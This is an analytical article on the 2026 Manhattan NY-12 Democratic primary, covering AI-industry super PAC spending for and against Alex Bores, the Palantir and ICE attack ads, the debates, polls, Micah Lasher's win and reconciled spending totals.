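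By June Bores had made AI regulation "the central pillar of his campaign," according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026). His campaign said it had not planned this. At a May event with Representative Pat Ryan, Bores said he had not entered the race to make a point only about AI, but "if that's what we're going to fight on, happy to do that." He told Nichols that the race was "a chance to beat the machines, both artificial and political." The political machine was the Democratic establishment that supported Lasher.

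### The groups supporting Bores

By primary day, four super PACs were supporting Bores, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, an article for The Verge:

- Jobs and Democracy PAC is the Democratic arm of Public First Action, the nonprofit that received Anthropic's gift.
- You Can Push Back was created by Chris Larsen, a billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic.
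- Dream NYC started with a very large donation from one Anthropic employee.
- Guardrails Alliance drew its money mainly from unions, progressive groups and individual tech workers.

Larsen pledged about $3.5 million. He had spent nearly $2 million of it by the day before the vote, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report. He told the Associated Press that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation, although the money behind those threats came from OpenAI's president and investors, not the company.

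Guardrails Alliance was the smallest and newest of the four. It registered in May and bought its first ads, two videos for $250,000, less than a week before the vote. Its funders include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026), an article in The American Prospect. Adam Green, a board member of its sister nonprofit, compared the plan to "the torpedo blowing up the Death Star," because the group could not match the industry's spending.

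Wimbish's headline called Bores a "defector," which shows how a sympathetic writer could use his time at Palantir to his advantage. The label slightly oversimplifies his career. Wimbish wrote that Bores "quit the industry for public service," but after Palantir, Bores worked at two other technology companies for about three years before running for office.

Bores's supporters made little use of his background in their ads. Jobs and Democracy PAC's February ad was about "right-wing billionaires" who, in another line that NBC News quoted, "bankroll hate, fund lies." The narrator of a Guardrails Alliance video said "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions to buy the seat, and asked viewers to send them a message. In another supportive ad, which Izaguirre described, a robotic voice claimed to be an AI super PAC paid for by Trump's megadonors and "designed to destroy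 Alex Bores." The lines that reporters quoted mention AI only in connection with the people attacking him, and none mentions Palantir or his computer science degree.

The campaign's own guidance may help explain this. Candidates cannot coordinate with super PACs, but they can use a public website to show which messages they want voters to hear. Bores's page, according to the Politico article *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), described him as a lawmaker who had stood up to powerful interests and "spent his career fighting for progressive values," and said the message should reach "especially Seniors, Women over the age of 55 and progressive voters." Bores could point to his student labor campaigns and his record in the Assembly, but he had also spent more than four years at Palantir, which few progressive voters in 2026 would have counted as fighting for their values.

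In the weeks before the vote, Schlossberg suggested on X that bots and fake accounts were working against him on Bores's behalf. According to Nguyen, Politico then verified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting pro-Bores content and found evidence linking them to the super PAC You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Nothing Nguyen describes shows that Bores or his campaign was involved.

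Spending on both sides rose steeply in June:

| Date of report | Supporting Bores | Opposing Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June, after the June 4 debate | More than $6.3 million | More than $4.1 million | City & State |
| June 17 | More than $10 million from groups partly funded by Anthropic, plus Larsen's $3.5 million pledge | $7.6 million | Newsday |
| June 23 | $19.4 million | $8.15 million | Nguyen |

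When the Guardrails Alliance ad accused AI oligarchs of trying to buy the seat, technology donors on Bores's side were outspending those on the other side by more than two to one. The sources may not count the same groups in the same way, but they clearly show that donors on Bores's side spent more.

### From ICE to "bought and sold"

Leading the Future kept using the immigration message after January. In late February, NBC News quoted a new digital ad from Think Big whose narrator said, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE." This claim was easier to defend than the January line about "Bores' tech," because Palantir did work for ICE. But Palantir was not Bores's company, and he had left almost seven years earlier.

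Vlasto had already said the group ran these ads because immigration was a potent issue in a Democratic primary. He did not claim that ICE was the reason for its opposition to Bores, so the group could easily replace the message once another seemed more useful.

Think Big slowed its spending at the end of April, then returned to television in May, booking $350,000 of airtime. Around mid-May, it began running an ad that questioned why Bores had really left Palantir, a subject Bloomberg Government had raised in February. Politico did not report whether the ad cited the personnel complaint or the exit interview. When accused of working for an ICE contractor, Bores could answer that he had quit in protest. He relied on that part of his story most, so it made sense for his opponents to challenge it.

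At the same time, Think Big argued that Bores was beholden to Anthropic and other wealthy technology donors. Vlasto told Politico that any support Bores had was due to "direct financial investments" by Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds. By late May he was saying Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic" (Nguyen 2026, *AI tried to bury this politician*). In early June, Think Big was running a television ad claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores.

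"Any support" was an exaggeration, since the state AFL-CIO, several large unions and U.S. Representative Ryan had endorsed Bores. Vlasto also said that Anthropic and its allies "were with him at the beginning of his campaign." There is some evidence for that, since donors affiliated with AI safety groups were already giving to Bores in the quarter he launched his campaign. But Jobs and Democracy PAC did not enter the race until February, after Think Big had run two ads against him, and Larsen described his own spending as a reaction to the attacks.

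The group did not explain why it changed its emphasis, but a likely reason is that its opponents had given it new material. In January, Bores could present himself as one candidate facing a super PAC backed by billionaires. By mid-May, the groups supporting him had together spent more than Think Big, and one of them belonged to a cryptocurrency billionaire. The new message also targeted his claim to be the candidate who would stand up to technology companies, whereas the ICE ads had mainly let him point out that a Palantir co-founder was helping to pay for them.

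It had another advantage for Leading the Future, because Bores's rivals could use it without defending the AI industry.

### The June 4 debate

The four leading candidates were "generally agreeable" throughout a forum on April 15, according to West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Take on Key Issues, Trump in Panel at 92NY* (2026). Seven weeks later, Lasher and Schlossberg spent much of the first televised debate, on the local channel PIX11, attacking Bores.

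The debate's first question was about protecting jobs from AI. City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026) reported that within 30 seconds Lasher was calling himself the only candidate "who is not backed by any of the big AI companies." He then accused Bores of telling voters "half the story." Izaguirre reported Lasher as saying that one AI company was spending millions to defeat Bores, but Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect him and a crypto billionaire was spending $3.5 million. Lasher also cited an "A" rating that a pro-crypto group had given Bores.

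He was right that Bores had powerful friends in the technology industry, but his details were imprecise. Larsen had pledged the $3.5 million but had not yet spent it all. The Anthropic figure probably understated spending by groups linked to the company, because less than two weeks later the Associated Press reported that Public First's affiliate had spent more than $6 million on Bores. Describing the spending as Anthropic's own was also wrong, because Public First Action had other donors. Brad Carson, who leads the group, told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, though voters could not check this.

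Lasher had large outside support too. City & State counted more than $7.5 million in spending for him at that point, including money from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. That was about $1.2 million more than the spending for Bores. Bores stood out because so much of his support came from people with a stake in the industry he wanted to regulate.

Schlossberg made a different claim, that the regulation Bores proposed was "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control. The claim has some basis, since the RAISE Act lets each company write the safety plan it must then follow. The Associated Press reported that Leading the Future had also gone along with the weaker version that Hochul signed. But if the companies had liked the law that much, they are unlikely to have let their investors spend millions to defeat its author. Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates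 Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026) reports that in the same debate, Bores called for a tax on the use of AI and for taking ownership stakes in AI companies. Anthropic would have no more reason than OpenAI to welcome either proposal.

Bores answered, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" and said that "Trump disinformation" was coming from inside the party. He also argued that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. None of this addressed what Lasher had said about Larsen and Anthropic. Bores could have answered directly that he could not control what outside groups spent and that his proposals would bind his supporters' companies as well as his opponents'.

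Schlossberg brought up Palantir during a question about private immigration detention, and the candidates argued over why Bores had left. "I quit Palantir because of the work with ICE," Bores said, and "I put my morals over my career." This version of his explanation gave the ICE work as his only reason and left out the burnout and the long job search. By then, a rival and a super PAC were both openly disputing his explanation.

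After one tense exchange, the moderators cut Bores off for a commercial break. Three of the five commercials were about him. The first was Think Big's "bought and sold" ad, the second was the one with the robotic voice, and the third presented him as a champion of the working class. When the debate resumed, Bores said he was nothing like the person in the attack ads but was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well."

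Conway called the evening a "triangular firing squad." Lasher told reporters afterward that Bores was "perpetrating a fraud on the voters." In an informal poll on PIX11's website, 40 percent of 1,417 respondents thought Bores had won and 38 percent chose Lasher. Anyone could vote in the poll, so it is weak evidence of opinion in the district.

In a June 9 debate hosted by NY1 and WNYC, Bores again faced "the most sustained attacks," according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026). Lasher told him, "I chose public service. You chose Palantir," according to Goldiner's New York Daily News report, *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI*. This was harder to answer than Think Big's ads because Lasher made no claim about what Bores had built or whether ICE had used it. Goldiner quoted Bores as replying,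 "I've been leading the fight in regulating this technology."

### Technical knowledge and independence

Bores wanted his background to convince voters that he understood technology companies well enough to control them. Schlossberg and Lasher concluded instead that he was too close to one part of the industry to be an independent regulator. Schlossberg said what mattered most was whether regulators were "disinterested," and later told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

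Bores's link to Anthropic came through money and shared views, not employment. He never worked there, and the company did not exist when he left Palantir in 2019. He knew the technical arguments about AI safety and had passed a law based on them, which appealed to donors who cared about those arguments, many of whom work at AI companies or invest in them. The expertise he cited as a qualification therefore helped bring in the support that his rivals used against him.

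There is good reason to worry about that kind of support even if nobody asks for a favor, because House members face reelection every two years, and a group that spends millions for a candidate in one primary can stay out of the next or help an opponent. Larsen had interests in AI and cryptocurrency, both of which Congress regulates. Voters could wonder whether Bores would find it harder to oppose these donors than to oppose others, even if he wasn't corrupt.

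But the policies Bores is best known for would also bind Anthropic. The RAISE Act applies to every large developer of frontier models, and he had written it before the super PACs on his side spent anything. He rejected the idea of a corporate feud in a statement to the Associated Press, saying, "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another." Carson similarly described the fight as "two philosophical movements fighting it out," though he conceded that "all of them have wealthy supporters."

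Carson also said that his group would "win either way" and that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too." If so, Bores was wrong to suggest that OpenAI would be delighted with any of his rivals, and Lasher was wrong to imply that Anthropic's allies needed Bores in particular. The groups were fighting mostly over how the result would affect other politicians. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side would use the victory "as sort of a threat towards other candidates."

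### The polls and the effect of the attacks

At the start of March, Bores clearly led only the minor candidates. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), a polling memo that promoted Conway's chances, reported a survey of 500 likely voters from February 25 to March 2. Schlossberg led, Conway had 16 percent, and Bores and Lasher had 11 percent each. The margin of error was 4.38 points.

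Later that month, Public Policy Polling (2026) found Bores at 20 percent when it named only the four leading candidates. Many voters had no opinion of even the famous ones, Schlossberg (40 percent) and Conway (44 percent).

Emerson College surveyed 425 likely primary voters for PIX11 on May 16 and 17. Lasher had 22 percent, Bores 20, Schlossberg 11 and Conway 10, and 32 percent were undecided. The margin of error was 4.8 points. Bores led Lasher 27 to 19 percent among men but trailed him 24 to 15 among women, which may be why his campaign wanted its message to reach older women.

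Internal polls from the week before had shown Bores narrowly ahead. One was from a super PAC supporting him, but the other was from Conway's campaign, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate his support.

Bores trailed Lasher 32 to 21 percent among older voters in a Siena College Research Institute poll for AARP, which surveyed 416 likely voters aged 50 and over. A campaign manager in a neighboring district had complained that Emerson assumed the unusual turnout that Zohran Mamdani inspired in the 2025 mayoral race, according to Jewish Insider (2026). Mamdani's voters were unusually young. If Emerson made the same assumption in NY-12 and the electorate was older, Lasher's real lead was probably larger than the two points Emerson found.

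Many reporters and strategists thought the attacks had helped Bores. Politico suggested they might be his "greatest asset," and Nguyen compared them to a free, multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. Cass said the campaign had expected to work hard to interest voters in AI, but Leading the Future "started doing that work for us." Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, told Politico that at times he had "wondered if the anti-Bores group was in cahoots with him." Bores was already one of the front-runners when he bought his first ad on May 11, nearly seven months after he entered the race.

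The best evidence that the spending against Bores backfired is the support he gained because of the fight. Ryan, the first member of New York's congressional delegation to endorse him, did so partly because of AI and said the spending was "10x backfiring." Our Revolution, a progressive group founded by Senator Bernie Sanders, disagreed with Bores about military funding for Israel but backed him because it wanted someone in Congress who would challenge the technology industry. Larsen's money is also evidence, if his account of his motive is true.

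It is less clear that the attack ads themselves won votes. Bores's campaign told Nguyen that in its internal polling, voters who had received negative information about Bores were more inclined to support him. But people who follow politics closely are more likely both to remember an attack and to know the candidate's record, so the attacks may not have caused their support. Viewers also saw a lot of praise for Bores. In May, groups supporting him placed about $2 million in television ads, nearly six times what Think Big had booked. The two polls that put him at 20 percent were taken two months apart, so they show no growth in his support.

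Most of these judgments also came before most of the attacks. Nguyen's May article estimated that Leading the Future had spent $2.4 million against Bores, and the total reached $8.15 million by primary day. Think Big therefore spent roughly 70 percent of that money after reporters started to conclude that the campaign was backfiring.

Tiffany Muller, who runs a campaign finance reform group, told Politico about that year's Senate primary in Illinois, which Juliana Stratton won by nearly 100,000 votes even though a crypto-backed PAC spent $10 million against her. Stratton, like Bores, also had heavy spending on her side, in her case from Governor J.B. Pritzker. The example shows that a candidate with enough help can survive such an attack, but not that the attack itself helps the candidate.

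It was also unclear whether AI would decide many votes. The New Yorker informally canvassed the district in June and found residents just as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as about AI, according to Nguyen. Goldiner reported that some analysts expected geography to matter more than any of these issues, because the West Side, Lasher's base, usually casts more votes than the East Side.

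## The primary result and what followed, June to December 2026

Lasher won the Democratic primary on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher beat Bores by "a few thousand votes," according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Lasher didn't need a majority because New York holds no runoff in federal primaries.

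The early count was close enough to suggest a late result, but Lasher soon pulled away, and the Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m. West Side Spirit called it predictable that the contest came down to the Assembly members for the West Side and the East Side.

Lasher's Republican opponent in November was Caroline Shinkle, a lawyer with about $74,000 in campaign funds. Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by more than six to one, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026), from the local news site Gothamist.

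In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

### What the spending totals count

Think Big was the only committee in Leading the Future's network that spent against Bores, so its total is also the network's total against him. Transformer's *Think Big* page, which draws on FEC records, gives the final figure as $8.16 million. Most of the lower published figures are earlier running totals of the same spending. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that Think Big filed on June 10 shows a running total of $6.47 million. A week later, the Associated Press report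 *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gave both "more than $7 million" and $7.6 million for what appears to be the same spending.

The totals for Bores vary more because four super PACs supported him and the largest spent most of its money at the end. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $3.9 million to the FEC by June 10. It ultimately spent $15.03 million, according to Transformer, so about three-quarters of its spending came in the last two weeks. Think Big added only about $1.7 million in that time. The late purchases for Bores listed in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* include television, digital and newspaper ads, digital billboards and a $3,330 billboard on a truck.

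The three smaller groups account for the remaining $4.4 million or so of the $19.4 million that Nguyen reported on primary day. Adding the money against Bores gives the widely quoted total of $27 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, counted only the Leading the Future and Public First networks and arrived at $21.3 million. Transformer's figures for those networks add up to about $23.2 million, and it is unclear why the two totals differ. AI Directory put spending by all outside groups in the race at roughly $12 million, but that was before most of the June spending.

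| Published figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million against Bores | Think Big, to about June 17 | Brown and colleagues |
| $8.16 million against Bores | Think Big, final | Transformer |
| More than $10 million for Bores | Several groups with links to Anthropic, to about June 17 | Brown and colleagues |
| $15.03 million for Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC alone, final | Transformer |
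| About $12 million overall | All outside groups in the race, before the late surge | AI Directory |
| $21.3 million overall | The two main AI networks, for and against Bores | Sledge |
| $27 million overall | AI-related super PACs, $19 million for Bores and $8 million against | Rogelberg |
| More than $39 million overall | All outside spending in the race | Campbell and Wuthmann |

The largest total includes the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg gave to a super PAC for Lasher. Adding that contribution to Think Big's spending gives about $18 million, close to what the super PACs spent for Bores.

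Rogelberg's headline attributed the $27 million to Anthropic and OpenAI, a simplification that the records don't support. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about $15.4 million of it from the nonprofit Public First Action, most of whose donors are undisclosed. Anthropic says its own gifts to the nonprofit cannot pay for election work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a related super PAC, Public First. That committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios. People at Anthropic therefore helped pay for the campaign for Bores, but nobody outside Public First Action can say how large their share was.

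These totals also leave out direct gifts to the candidates. By early June, Bores had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the ads against him, according to Transformer.

### Whether the Palantir attack worked

Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but no published exit poll, message test or precinct analysis isolates the effect of the Palantir ads. A good test would have been to show an ad to a random half of a sample of NY-12 Democrats and compare the two halves' support for Bores. The closest evidence was his campaign's internal polling, which could not separate the ads' effect from the habits of people who follow politics.

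The spending records don't resolve the question either, because Think Big's filings list purchases by medium, such as "television advertising," not by message. The $8.16 million paid for ads about the RAISE Act, ICE, Bores's reasons for leaving Palantir and his donors. The only amount clearly spent on the January ICE ad is its first purchase of $326,000.

Because the result was close, a small effect could have decided it. Each voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if Lasher won by 4,000, for example, 2,000 switches would have produced a tie. A narrow defeat is poor evidence for any single cause, since the Palantir ads, Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's money and many other things may each have moved that many voters.

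The timing gives some reason to doubt that the ICE ad was the main reason for the result. Lasher finished 17 points above his share in Emerson's mid-May poll, when about a third of voters were undecided. By then the attacks had largely moved on to Bores's donors and his reasons for leaving Palantir, so voters who decided in June heard about the company as part of a broader argument that he was too close to the technology industry.

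Lasher also had advantages unrelated to Palantir. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia, and Hochul stood beside him on election night. His supporters could point to his long experience in government. Tara Innes, a campaign volunteer from Stuyvesant Town, told Campbell and Wuthmann that Lasher was "the most knowledgeable on policy" and would be the most effective of the candidates. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win. The West Side's larger vote would have put Bores at a disadvantage even if nobody had mentioned his work at Palantir.

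Progressives were the voters most likely to object to Bores's work for an ICE contractor, and the evidence about them is mixed. Several left-wing groups endorsed Bores in May, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher enlists Mamdani, Platner media consultant in NY-12 race* (2026). By then there had been four months of ads and news stories about Palantir, so the subject evidently did not put off everyone on the left. Lasher was not an obvious choice for progressives because he opposed legislative efforts to block US weapons sales to Israel, but he hired a media consultant who had worked for Mayor Mamdani and was reportedly helping to win them over.

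Mamdani endorsed nobody in NY-12, although he lives there. He backed candidates in three other House primaries in the city. Two had won by the end of the night, and the third was in a close race. His support might have helped Bores more than another few million dollars of advertising. There is no evidence that Mamdani withheld it because of Bores's Palantir background.

The crowded field makes the result even harder to interpret. More than 60 percent of voters chose someone other than Lasher, and the ballot did not record second choices. If Schlossberg and Conway had dropped out, their supporters might have split evenly between the two leaders or gone mostly to one of them. An attack on Bores could also have driven voters to one of the other six candidates instead of Lasher.

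Calvin gave the opposite account of the attacks. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." But candidates who start with little name recognition usually gain support during a campaign, and Bores was still at 11 percent at the start of March, after almost three months of attacks. Calvin's organization, which supports AI regulation, also had an interest in showing that attacks on its allies fail.

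The ads could have both helped and hurt Bores. They made him nationally known and brought in donors, but they also gave some Manhattan Democrats a reason to hesitate. He came so close to winning one of the party's most desirable seats that his work at Palantir cannot have made him unacceptable to most of the Democrats who might otherwise have supported him.

### How each side read the defeat

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss. Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it." That is a lot to infer from one statement. Boasting would have annoyed the congressman the district was about to elect, who had just criticized both sides, and it would have drawn attention to his support for the same law.

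Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had fallen short. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation from winning, and that Public First Action could not say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion." His group had opposed the RAISE Act, but his assessment is fair to both sides.

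Like other observers before the vote, he thought the networks were mainly trying to influence other politicians. If so, Bores's defeat sent them a mixed signal. A state legislator could conclude that writing an AI law brings $8 million in attacks, or that it brings $19 million in support and a chance at a seat in Congress.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won his state Senate race on the same day as the New York primary, after the White House had pressured him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, according to Axios, and said he would continue his work on AI in the Senate.

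Kovacevich doubted that AI had mattered much to voters in any of these races. Rogelberg cited a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39. The survey was national, and AI was far more prominent in NY-12 than elsewhere. Even so, it suggests that many voters agreed with Bores on AI, the subject he had built his campaign around, but that few were likely to base their vote on it.

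### Palantir in other races

By December, Bores was still the only candidate Leading the Future had spent money to defeat, so the network had not spent money to use a Palantir connection against anyone else. Citation Needed put its spending against him at $8.2 million. Think Big spent another $10.6 million, all of it supporting other Democrats. In New York, that included about $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres and about $290,000 for Yvette Clarke, according to Citation Needed.

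Other Democratic primaries in 2026 suggest that attacks over Palantir connections were common but not reliably effective. Brad Lander won his House primary in the neighboring district on June 23, despite ads about the city's investment in Palantir. In Illinois, Juliana Stratton had won her Senate primary after criticizing her rival's Palantir donations. Neither race is a close parallel to Bores's, since Lander had Mamdani's endorsement and had never worked for Palantir, and Stratton had Governor Pritzker's money.

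### The super PACs after June

On June 24, the day after the New York primary, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent about $616,000 on a House candidate in Arizona, according to *Tech Influence Watch*. Leading the Future itself still had $31.5 million at the end of the month. A spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

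Public First's network had much less money left. Jobs and Democracy PAC had devoted about 81 percent of its election spending for the whole cycle to Bores, who lost his primary, and it had only $670,000 at the end of September. This limited what it could do for other candidates. It spent smaller sums in other races, including about $599,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans and $400,000 for the Democrat Colin Allred.

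Both networks then largely avoided close races. Five days before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He wrote that AI's role in the midterms might turn out to be "the story of a single race." Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group critical of corporate money in politics, told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

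The retreat may also have been strategic. A group that wants access to members of Congress can get it cheaply by supporting incumbents who are going to win anyway, which Kovacevich had noted in June was what AI super PACs usually did. The NY-12 campaign, by contrast, had been expensive, made the group's donors an issue and produced a nominee with much the same views on AI.

Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive race that fall. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan's (2026) article in The Next Web, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. One of them, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers and began advertising only in mid-October. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Voters also rejected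 AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night.

Democrats won control of Congress, Chow (2026) reported in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own side had backed some of the losing Republicans, and many of them would have lost in a good Democratic year whatever their views on AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

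AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to Stan, and roughly a third of it went to the fight over Bores. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The Assembly term Bores was serving when he lost ends on December 31, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect the next day.
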